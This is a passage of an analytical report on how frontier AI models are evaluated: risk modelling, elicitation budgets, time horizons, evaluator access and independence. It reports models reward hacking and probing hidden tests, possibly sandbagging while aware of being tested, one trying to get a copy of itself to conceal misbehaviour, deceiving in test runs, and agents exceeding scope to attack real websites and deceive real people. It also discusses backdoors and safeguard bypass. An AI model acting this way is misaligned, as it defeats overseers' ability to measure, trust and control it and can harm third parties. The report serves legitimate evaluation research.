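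Even a test that matches its threat model well needs a standard for passing. Stelling and colleagues found no developer whose policy set a measurable target for safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for attacks. Without a target, an evaluator can report how often an attack worked but not whether that rate is too high.

### Putting numbers on the risk

Some researchers want to estimate risk itself, since a capability score leaves out how many attackers there are and how much damage they would do. Murray and colleagues propose starting with a scenario and an estimate of its risk without AI. Experts then judge how each step of the scenario would change if a model could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. A computer combines their estimates by repeatedly drawing values from each expert's range of uncertainty, which produces a distribution of possible outcomes instead of a single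 figure.

A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applied this approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. According to its risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm in seven of them. The estimated increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and greater damage, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios.

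The evidence behind these results is thin. Nine human experts gave estimates for one of the scenarios. Language models playing the part of experts supplied the estimates at scale, and a human expert checked them for implausible values. The human experts also disagreed more as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which is where their judgement would matter most. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions, but argue that publishing them is still worthwhile because specialists can then see exactly which estimate they dispute.

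*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes modelling risk with Bayesian networks, diagrams of linked probabilities that can represent steps that depend on one another. Benchmarks and red teaming would supply evidence for different parts of the network, since no single benchmark can determine whether a model crosses an intolerable level of risk. In an April 2026 review of the field, Ziosi and colleagues still considered risk modelling for frontier AI immature and warned that numerical scores can create a false sense of precision. For now, risk models are better suited to choosing the next test, by showing which uncertain step affects the risk estimate most, than to deciding whether to release an AI model.

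### The objection that threat models are speculative

Critics often say that threat models describe harms that may never happen and steer testing towards a few catastrophes. The developer Cohere makes the first criticism in its safety policy, which Stelling and colleagues quote. Cohere excludes radiological and nuclear risks, and self-replicating models, on the grounds that studies of them are "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

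There is good evidence for the second complaint. Nine of the twelve developers in that review track two to four areas of risk, typically cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation or loss of control. Most don't explain why they left others out, and none commits to a process for discovering new risks. Some harms also fit the method badly. Ziosi and colleagues note that discrimination is hard to express as a risk estimate, and Murray and colleagues do not claim their approach works for slow, diffuse effects such as labour market disruption.

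Stelling and colleagues give the main reply to the charge of speculation, which is that waiting for firm evidence could mean waiting for a disaster. Older industries such as aviation could learn from accidents, but some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, and capabilities may improve before adequate safeguards exist. Avoiding threat models would still leave guesswork, because choosing a benchmark involves guessing which harms matter. Goemans and colleagues argue that stating the reasoning openly at least lets people see where they disagree.

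This reply is persuasive against the charge of speculation. That charge is weak in cybersecurity, where Google DeepMind could start from thousands of real cases, but stronger for loss of control, which has no comparable record. The reply doesn't justify a short list of risks, though, because an irreversible harm is just as bad when nobody has listed it. Evaluators therefore need some open-ended testing alongside the tests derived from threat models. Goemans and colleagues add monitoring after release, with a commitment to revise the safety argument if a new kind of attack appears.

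Outsiders can criticise a threat model only if they can read it. Meta and xAI were the only two of the twelve developers to publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. SaferAI also develops risk models, so its scoring favours developers that use them, but anyone can check whether a policy contains a scenario. The count doesn't cover the outside evaluators who test the developers' models, although the reporting standard STREAM includes criteria on threat relevance. Full publication is also risky, since a detailed scenario could give an attacker ideas. Barnett and Thiergart propose that developers publish their assumptions unless doing so would alert malicious actors to new threats, and that independent experts review the justifications.

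## Elicitation and the validity of results

Once it has a threat model and a threshold, the biosecurity group still has to decide how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities. Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is, so a score applies to a model together with its harness and its budget. The budget is the tokens, attempts, time and money that the evaluators allow.

### How much the set-up matters

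OpenAI tests hacking ability on cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. GPT-5.5 did better on them when the harness used compaction, a way of keeping the important parts of a long run available to the model. Evaluators whose harness lacked compaction would have measured lower performance.

Some changes of set-up matter much less. In January 2026, METR moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, an open-source framework from AISI. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models under both. Two, GPT-4o and o3, scored significantly higher under Vivaria, which METR attributed to its scaffold. But the differences were small, and they almost disappeared on METR's newer set of tasks.

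Token budget has had larger effects. In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Performance rose with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each tenfold increase produced a roughly similar gain. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no plateau, and required no special skill from the operator. The choice of model mattered more. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the corporate network attack, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8.

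AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a healthcare benchmark, every model's results levelled off within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying out an exploit.

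AISI also found that the number of tokens an agent needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week-long task billions. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, which are often the ones that matter most for safety. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete its range "The Last Ones", and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

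### When a score is only a lower bound

If performance is still improving when the budget runs out, the score is a lower bound on what the model can do. AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was still making progress at the 100-million-token limit. A score above a danger threshold is enough to show that the model has crossed it, but with a score below the threshold, the model might still cross it given a larger budget. This is awkward because developers would like to quote a score below the threshold.

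The obvious remedy is to raise the budget until the curve flattens, and AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" on this basis. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a flat curve may reflect either a real limit or a harness that kept the model from using the extra tokens well. The choice of tasks can also flatten the curve. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), extra compute changes little if the tasks are too easy, or so hard that the model rarely reaches a correct answer.

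An obstacle early in a test can also prevent a model from showing abilities that are tested later. Mythos Preview failed to complete AISI's industrial range, "Cooling Tower", because it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part. AISI therefore drew no conclusion about the model's skill at attacking industrial equipment.

### What one success costs

A low success rate can be alarming if attempts are cheap. OpenAI recommends that evaluators consider the expected cost per success, which is the cost of one attempt divided by the success rate. If an attempt costs $200 and 2% of attempts succeed, a success costs $10,000 on average. That is probably too much for a beginner with a small budget but very little for a criminal company.

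The actual cost of a success can vary widely around the average. With those figures, an attacker has a 36% chance of no success after 50 attempts, and would need 149 attempts, costing nearly $30,000, for a 95% chance of at least one. Spending more per attempt can also lower the average cost per success. If spending $1,000 on each attempt raised the success rate to 20%, that average would fall to $5,000.

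The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, which is often false when the success rate is an average over different tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with the mixed third. An evaluator should therefore do the calculation for each task separately, and should check that an attacker could recognise a success. An attacker can easily tell whether an exploit has opened a computer, but would find it much harder to tell whether a plausible laboratory protocol works.

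### A procedure for automated tests

Two official documents describe how to get from a question to a score. The American one, NIST AI 800-2, comes from CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISI published a draft and took comments until 31 March 2026. NIST's notice, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, says consistent practices in this area are only beginning to emerge. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) notes that the draft's practices are voluntary.

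The other is the July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which builds on the NIST draft and refers readers to it for much of the detail. The guide excludes tests of agents, but many of its steps also apply to them, and AISI expects the network's next guidance to focus on agent tests.

After defining what they want to measure, evaluators choose their tests, usually from public benchmarks. The network asks them to write down what each benchmark claims to measure and to read some of the questions themselves. They should be wary of saturated benchmarks, on which the best models all score too highly to be told apart. The network also warns that automatic marking draws evaluators towards skills that a machine can mark easily, which may not be the skills they care about.

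Evaluators next fix the protocol, which covers the questions, prompt format, settings and scoring. Scoring should be the same for every model, but wording that suits one model may suit another badly, so how far to standardise prompts depends on the purpose of the test. The conditions should also resemble real use as far as the budget allows.

Elicitation, which NIST calls "performance optimisation", comes next. Evaluators adjust the prompts and settings, check the results and record each change. One of the most common serious mistakes is to make these adjustments on the same questions that produce the final score. The network recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% of the total for tuning, and 20–30% kept unseen until the end. With 200 questions, the biosecurity group might explore with four, tune on 150 and reserve 46.

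Without the separation, the group could mistake a lucky score for a better prompt. If the model had a 50% chance of answering each of the 46 questions correctly, whichever prompt it got, chance alone would move each score by about seven percentage points (one standard error). If the group tried twenty prompts, the best would score about 64% on average, and the group would think it had found a better prompt. Forty-six questions is also a small sample, and the network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb.

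Evaluators should use small test runs to find the obvious bugs before starting the full run. The network recommends several trials per question, since a model's output varies even at the setting meant to make it most predictable. If a second model marks the answers, evaluators should compare a sample of its marks with human ones. They should also keep complete logs and record the model version, provider and settings, because nobody can later check an average score without them.

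Debugging continues throughout and mostly consists of reading transcripts, especially of failures and odd results. Sometimes the problem is that a provider is serving a compressed or misconfigured version of the model. To catch this, the network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large gaps. This is sensible, but an external evaluator who looks for bugs only when its score is lower than the developer's will tend to agree with the developer.

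### Equal terms and METR's time horizon

A standard harness makes models easier to compare but can understate their capabilities. To limit this, OpenAI asks outside capability evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex when they test its models, and advises them on how to get the best performance. The advice is useful, but it also lets the developer influence how thoroughly outsiders elicit a model's capabilities.

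METR's time horizon is the best-known measure that depends on standard conditions. For each task, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of the times of their successful attempts. It then runs a model six times on each task, with a limit on tokens and time. Before the main runs, METR chooses a harness and fixes spurious failures on a small separate set of tasks.

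METR next fits a curve to the results. If *t* is the human time for a task and *p* is the model's chance of completing it, the standard version is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂(*t*)

where α reflects the model's ability and β how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. At a 50% chance the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. With invented values of α = 6 and β = 1, and time in minutes, the 50% horizon is 64 minutes. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds four times in five, is only about 24 minutes.

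The horizon measures how difficult tasks are, not how long the model works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can replace an employee for two hours, because METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with a clear measure of success, and its human testers lacked the background knowledge of someone who does the job every day.

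The estimates depend heavily on the tasks. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, and GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while one GPT-4 version's fell by more than half. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks it expected to take a person eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

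Two reanalyses disagree with METR about details but not about the main trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were nearly equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how the analysis treated human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

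The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. On AISI's own cyber tasks, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. It also made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. Giving every model the same budget is fair in one sense, but a small budget hides much of the newer models' advantage.

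By May 2026 METR was warning that its suite gave unreliable results above 16 hours. It published an update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes much longer and more open-ended tasks, some of which call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. Yet *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports a horizon of about a working week for GPT-6 Astra. A long horizon on tasks with checkable answers is evidently poor evidence of judgement.

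### Five ways a score goes wrong

OpenAI lists five hazards that can distort a result even when the harness and budget are suitable.

| Hazard | What happens | Usual effect on a capability score | How evaluators check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | The model gets credit through a shortcut | Too high | Scan transcripts for cheating, then have people review the suspect runs |
| Refusals | The model declines the task | Too low | Count refusals and report how many samples they affected |
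| Contamination | The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high | Use private or new tasks; see whether the model can recite details of a task before solving it |
| Broken tasks | Files are missing, instructions are unclear or the marking is wrong | Too low, or too high if a shortcut is exposed | Inspect tasks that every model fails, and correct or remove faulty ones |
| Sandbagging | The model underperforms on purpose | Too low | Compare results with and without a reason to fail; read the model's reasoning |

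Even carefully built evaluations often contain broken tasks. When METR revised its suite, it removed 15 of the original 170 tasks and updated 53 others. The usual problems were confusing descriptions, marking errors and tasks that were easy to cheat on.

Reward hacking has been the most visible source of error in recent results. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's horizon at about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, and METR lowered the estimate to about 6 hours after excluding them.

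In June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the secret tests used to grade its work.

METR calculated the horizon in three ways. Counting cheating as failure, its standard method, gave 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Discarding the affected runs gave 71 hours, but the interval was wide, from 13 to 11,400 hours, because few long tasks were left. Counting cheating as success gave more than 270 hours. METR did not regard any of these as a robust measurement.

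None of the three methods is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting every cheat as a failure can understate the model's ability. Counting cheats as successes rewards a different skill from the one METR wanted to measure, although finding a flaw in a marking program is a kind of hacking ability. Closing the loophole and running the task again is better, but evaluators often lack the time before a release. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat.

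METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The conclusion may well have been correct, but it was less independent than one based on METR's own measurement would have been.

### When a model recognises the test

Sandbagging is the hardest of the five hazards to rule out, because a model that can recognise a test may also conceal that it has done so. Apollo Research looked for it in GPT-5.5 by creating situations in which high scores might lead the developer to block the model's release or make it unlearn what it knew. OpenAI reports that the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task.

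The model's written reasoning made this less reassuring. Apollo found moderate or stronger signs that GPT-5.5 suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples that gave it a reason to fail, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. The most likely explanation is that the reason to fail also revealed to the model that it was being tested. GPT-5.5 may have had no inclination to sandbag, or it may have answered honestly because it recognised that its honesty was being tested.

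The results are still somewhat reassuring. Since almost all the answers were correct, the model must also have answered correctly in nearly all the samples where it showed no clear sign of suspicion. But a model can suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. The International Network treats measuring such unwritten awareness as an open research problem, and asks evaluators to report any awareness they do see alongside the results.

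How much a model's awareness of being tested matters depends on the purpose of the test. If a model solves a hard problem without cheating, it has the ability even if it knew it was being tested. A low score is more doubtful, since the model may have failed on purpose. Good behaviour in a propensity test is the most doubtful result, because such a test is meant to show what the model does when it thinks its actions have real consequences.

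GPT-5.6 is an example of why bad behaviour can be easier to interpret. OpenAI's system card reports that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended in coding tasks. METR saw it reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI also told METR about incidents during internal use, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

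METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents, because a company that notices clumsy misconduct has a better chance of noticing something worse. It also credited OpenAI with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training could have taught it to hide its intentions. By the same reasoning, METR accepts that a later model that misbehaved much less might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible for a traditional pre-release test to distinguish a model that behaves better from one that hides its misbehavior, since that would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

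## What evaluators are allowed to see

METR's difficulty with GPT-5.6 is partly a problem of access. An evaluator who sees only a model's answers can't check how the developer trained the model or what the model has done inside the company. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes access to the model, access to information about it, and time. Having plenty of one only partly makes up for lacking another.

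### Access to the model

An evaluator with no special access has to wait for the public release and test the model through its filters. Limits on the number of requests may also leave too few results for reliable statistics.

Most pre-release testing is "black-box", meaning that evaluators send prompts and read outputs but can't look inside the model. In black-box testing, some evaluators get only the nearly finished model, while others also get earlier checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought, or the ability to switch off the filters.

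SecureBio's tests of GPT-5 illustrate how much evaluators' access matters. According to OpenAI's system card, the version with safeguards refused every prompt in SecureBio's agent tests. The helpful-only version substantially outperformed experienced people on the same tests, except the one that involved automating laboratory work.

Access to the chain of thought helps evaluators tell whether a model acted deliberately or by mistake. Apollo Research, which could read GPT-5's reasoning at a limited rate, found that the model acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs and that deceptive reasoning came before those actions. METR used another model to scan 789 runs for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. METR's staff also read transcripts and found that GPT-5 sometimes recognised that it was in a test, and once correctly named the task.

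"Grey-box" access adds a limited view of the model's internals, or some control over them. For example, evaluators may get log-probabilities, which show the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of giving a forbidden one-word answer. An evaluator who asks 100 times has a 13% chance of never seeing it, but one with log-probabilities can read off the 2% after asking once. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which can bring out abilities that safety training has suppressed and so better estimate the most the model can do. Evaluators who can see how each filter responded to a request can look for gaps in the filters directly.

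"White-box" access lets evaluators inspect the whole model, including its activations (the values inside the network as it processes a prompt) and its gradients (how its output would change if an input or an internal setting changed slightly). *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) describes how evaluators could use gradients to search for a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. Black-box testers would probably miss a backdoor unless they happened to type the trigger. But Charnock and colleagues found that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box methods on a closed model, so the evidence for these methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download.

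### Access to information

Some questions about a model can't be settled by testing it, however deep the access. Charnock and colleagues list four kinds of useful information:

- **Training data.** Knowing which dangerous subjects the data covered, and which the developer excluded, helps evaluators predict what the model may have learned.
- **Deployment settings.** If a model doesn't answer a question, the cause may be an instruction in its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and not a lack of knowledge.
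- **Internal test results.** Evaluators can compare these with their own results and investigate any conflict.
- **Safeguards.** Details of the filters and their known weaknesses let evaluators attack the weakest points directly.

For GPT-5, OpenAI gave METR all the key background information it requested. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed relevant capabilities or put direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. It also said it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results and no internal technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR said this information made it much more confident than it had been in its earlier pre-release evaluations.

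These were still assertions by the company under evaluation. METR could not have confirmed the assertion about training by sending the model more prompts. Full internal reports and transcripts would give evaluators evidence to check, but they can also contain hazardous details or trade secrets.

### Time and staff

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks, but many evaluators get far less. Charnock and colleagues report that external evaluators had one week with Claude Sonnet 4 and one week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The examples below come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that an AI model compiled from public documents and a person spot-checked. METR had seven days with GPT-4.5, three weeks with GPT-5 and two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 for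 eight days in April 2026. AISI had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Developers often don't disclose the testing time, so these cases may not be typical.

With three weeks or less, evaluators can usually run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they rarely have time to design new tests, build a suitable harness or repeat failed runs. Apollo Research received its first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January, twelve days before the launch. It expected the necessary experiments to take a significant amount of time and declined to give a formal assessment.

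Extra staff can read more transcripts in a week, but they can do little to speed up a test that takes a month to design. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing, so more days mean more hours of expert work. Large teams may also be less independent. For example, more than 70 experts from Microsoft's AI Red Team worked on GPT-5, and Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor.

When testing takes longer, the developer has to supervise the evaluators for longer and may have to delay the release. Developers and evaluators can reduce the time pressure by not tying their work to any single launch, as OpenAI and AISI did in 2025 with continuing tests of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse.

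The timing of access also matters. METR noted that if it had found serious risks of sabotage or self-replication in GPT-5, the best time to act would already have passed, because those risks also come from internal use and theft of the model.

### Three proposed access levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these dimensions into three access levels, AL1 to AL3, meant to match the EU code's standards of "appropriate" access. Each level includes everything in the one before.

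| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box access, checkpoints, helpful-only versions, chain of thought, control over filters | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | Activations, gradients, custom training objectives, full access to filters |
| Information | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal results, safeguard design and performance | Detailed evaluation methods, tool configurations | Detailed contents of training data, full internal reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
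| Time | At least 20 working days | No change | More than 20 working days |
| Might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large gains in capability | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the results |

AL1 is more demanding than its description as "minimal" suggests. Most of the testing periods above are too short to meet it. METR came closest when it tested GPT-5 for three weeks and received a first checkpoint four weeks before the release.

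Charnock and colleagues think developers could already provide AL2, because the added security risk is small and existing controls can manage it. OpenAI and Anthropic have already provided parts of it, giving the British and American institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with classifier scores and documented vulnerabilities. The levels are based on public information, so private arrangements may be better than they appear.

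Developers don't have to offer the same level of access on every dimension. If an evaluator has only a week, log-probabilities may help by giving precise results from fewer samples, while a large archive of internal documents would probably go unread. More access on one dimension can't always make up for less on another. For example, a backdoor may be very hard to find through a black-box interface even if the evaluator has the full training data.

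### What developers have provided

By default, OpenAI gives assessors access to models and information intended for the public, and it provides more when an evaluation requires it. For GPT-5, this included early checkpoints, selected internal results and versions with fewer safeguards. Where needed, OpenAI also agreed not to retain the evaluators' data. Some access came late. The helpful-only version in SecureBio's results is dated 26 July 2025, twelve days before the launch.

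Access to models' reasoning had improved by June 2026. METR received GPT-5.6 Sol's raw chain of thought through an API, whereas it had seen GPT-5's reasoning in only some of its assessments. It also received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, a guide to setting up OpenAI's Codex harness, and updated answers to a questionnaire about OpenAI's internal risks.

Anthropic gave evaluators a lot of information about Claude Opus 4.6 but much less time to test it. METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on the model (METR, 2026). For a separate 2026 review of a section on automated research, METR received a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. AISI had only three working days to test the model, and CAISI, the American institute, had one week.

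Disclosures by or about other developers give less detail. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists xAI among the companies that have provided access and free model use, but doesn't give the terms. Google's 2024 report on Gemini 1.5 Pro says only that external groups had black-box access for "a number of weeks".

### The security cost

Developers have real reasons to limit access. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) uses this case to illustrate accidental exposure. The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts in all.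 Google, which supported the project, has a stake as a developer in how much access outsiders get, although the paper notes that its views are not necessarily Google's.

Hurel and colleagues identify seven security risks. An adversary could steal the model, learn enough about the developer's methods to reconstruct its capabilities, manipulate the model, or bypass its safeguards. Sensitive material could also leak by accident, someone could steal an evaluator's login details, or access could continue after it should have ended. They treat "weaponisation", the use of the model to cause real harm, as a possible outcome of these risks.

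Their access–risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. A high rating means that kind of access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it.

| Kind of access | Risks rated high | Example of what could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Safeguard bypass | Someone exploits patterns in the model's refusals |
| Reading model internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Someone copies the weights |
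| Changing model internals | Manipulation, safeguard bypass, weaponisation, continued access | Someone inserts a backdoor |
| Configuration | None | The system prompt leaks (rated medium) |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | A competitor learns the developer's methods |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Sensitive findings leak |
| Connected tools and environment | Continued access | An attacker plants a backdoor in a tool |
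| Computing infrastructure | Stolen login details, continued access | An intruder proves hard to detect and remove |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that every kind of access carries some risk and that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most. They call the ratings indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their real examples come from outside third-party evaluation, such as the claim that the Chinese developer DeepSeek used OpenAI's public API to copy its models' abilities. The matrix is therefore more useful for choosing precautions than for estimating how often evaluators cause a breach. Developers often ask evaluators to find ways past safeguards, so the high rating for safeguard bypass should be read as the risk that those methods leak.

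Many of the precautions are standard in computer security. Developers can log sessions, require hardware security keys and make logins expire automatically. For deeper access, evaluators can work in an environment that prevents them from exporting the weights, or send instructions through an API while the model stays on the developer's servers. Contracts can require evaluators to destroy data and report breaches. These measures take staff time, which Charnock and colleagues count as a separate cost to the developer.

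### The incidents of summer 2026

Models can also go beyond the intended limits of a test. In "Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models", published on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) reported that this had happened in two incidents in July 2026, separate from the Hugging Face break-in, during tests run by AISI and by Irregular.

AISI gave its agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would, and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet, including attempts to deceive real people. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence that these actions caused real-world harm.

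The evaluation began on 25 July, and AISI discovered the problem on 28 July, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI contained the activity within about an hour, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation in real time. It also had not told the agents how they could and could not use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions led an agent to believe that it could not solve the task without going beyond its scope.

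In Irregular's tests, the models were not supposed to have internet access, but a configuration error connected them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real domain, and a model broke into the real website, apparently treating it as part of the exercise.

In its post, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing but no new rules. The review was to cover how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, and its expectations for isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident reporting. AISI announced more specific changes. It will require a justification for internet access, which it had allowed by default in cyber tests, and will monitor evaluations in real time. It is also adding checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

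The RUSI matrix, published two months before the incidents, would have been little help in anticipating them. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that models can misbehave by themselves, but their analysis covers only risks that people cause or amplify. Both incidents depended on what the models could reach on the internet, and AISI's also depended on the lack of filters. Neither required access to model internals, so a developer that worries only about protecting its weights would miss this danger.

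### The case against interface-only testing

Tlaie and Farrell compare black-box evaluation to doing biology without a microscope. The argument that black-box evaluation can't support strong safety claims starts from the fact that such claims cover requests nobody has tried. For example, the claim that a model will not help anyone make a virus goes beyond a test result showing that it refused 500 requests.

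The next premise, that evaluators can try only a tiny fraction of possible inputs, is hard to dispute. They can estimate how a model behaves in ordinary use from a random sample of real conversations, but that sample is much less useful for predicting how the model behaves when an attacker deliberately searches for unusual inputs.

Another part of the argument is that some dangers are unlikely to appear in a sample at all. A backdoor may activate only on an exact phrase, and a model may behave differently in another setting or underperform on purpose. A safe model and a dangerous one could then produce the same outputs, and an evaluator who saw nothing else could not tell them apart.

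These premises are enough to show that interface-only testing can't rule out hidden dangers. The conclusion that deeper access would solve the problem also depends on the weakest premise, that evaluators could find those dangers by looking inside the model. Researchers have promising tools, such as sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that are easier to interpret. But Tlaie and Farrell themselves say that even developers have limited insight into how their models work. A white-box search may find nothing because it used the wrong tool.

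Defenders of lighter access can reply that deeper access adds security risks and that many claims can be tested without it. AISI needed no access to GPT-5.5's weights to show that one attack pattern could defeat its safeguards. Black-box tests can also be enough when a model is far from a danger threshold. METR studied several potential harms and judged GPT-5 unlikely to be capable of them, with some margin, but said models closer to dangerous levels would need much more rigorous methods, perhaps including fine-tuning.

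Sometimes outsiders can contribute more by reviewing the developer's work than by testing the model themselves. To estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned the model before releasing it. Few outside groups have the infrastructure for such experiments, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with reviewers over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their feedback and published its reasons for rejecting some of their recommendations.

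The reply is convincing for narrow claims and for models well below a threshold. It is much weaker when a developer claims that a highly capable model has no hidden tendency to misbehave. Access to the weights might not settle that question either. Evaluators would also want training records and logs of the model's behaviour inside the company, which are easier to examine with nearly the same access as an employee.

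## The independence of evaluators

Evaluators who work closely with a developer can learn more about its models, but they also have more to lose if the developer stops inviting them. An evaluator can be independent in some ways and not in others. It might refuse a developer's money, for example, yet need the developer's permission to publish.

### Money and ownership

Many evaluators are non-profits, but their funding sources differ. METR is funded by donations, apart from a small contract with the European AI Office. It accepts no payment from developers and refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. However, it does accept free use of developers' models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a developer ended this arrangement, much of METR's work beyond evaluations would also become more expensive.

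SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, takes no money from others, and discloses in its public reports whether it received funding. Like OpenAI, it rules out payment that depends on the results. OpenAI says it offers to pay its assessors because the field needs stable funding. Even when no single payment depends on a result, an evaluator that depends on repeat contracts may be influenced by wanting to keep its client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud.

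Donations can raise the same problem. According to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, the non-profit evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. The donors placed no restrictions on the money, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026. But more than a third of its revenue came from employees of two companies it might evaluate. If their holdings include company shares, that revenue may also depend on how well the companies do. The policy counts only donors who were employees when they gave, so the percentages exclude gifts from people who had already left the companies.

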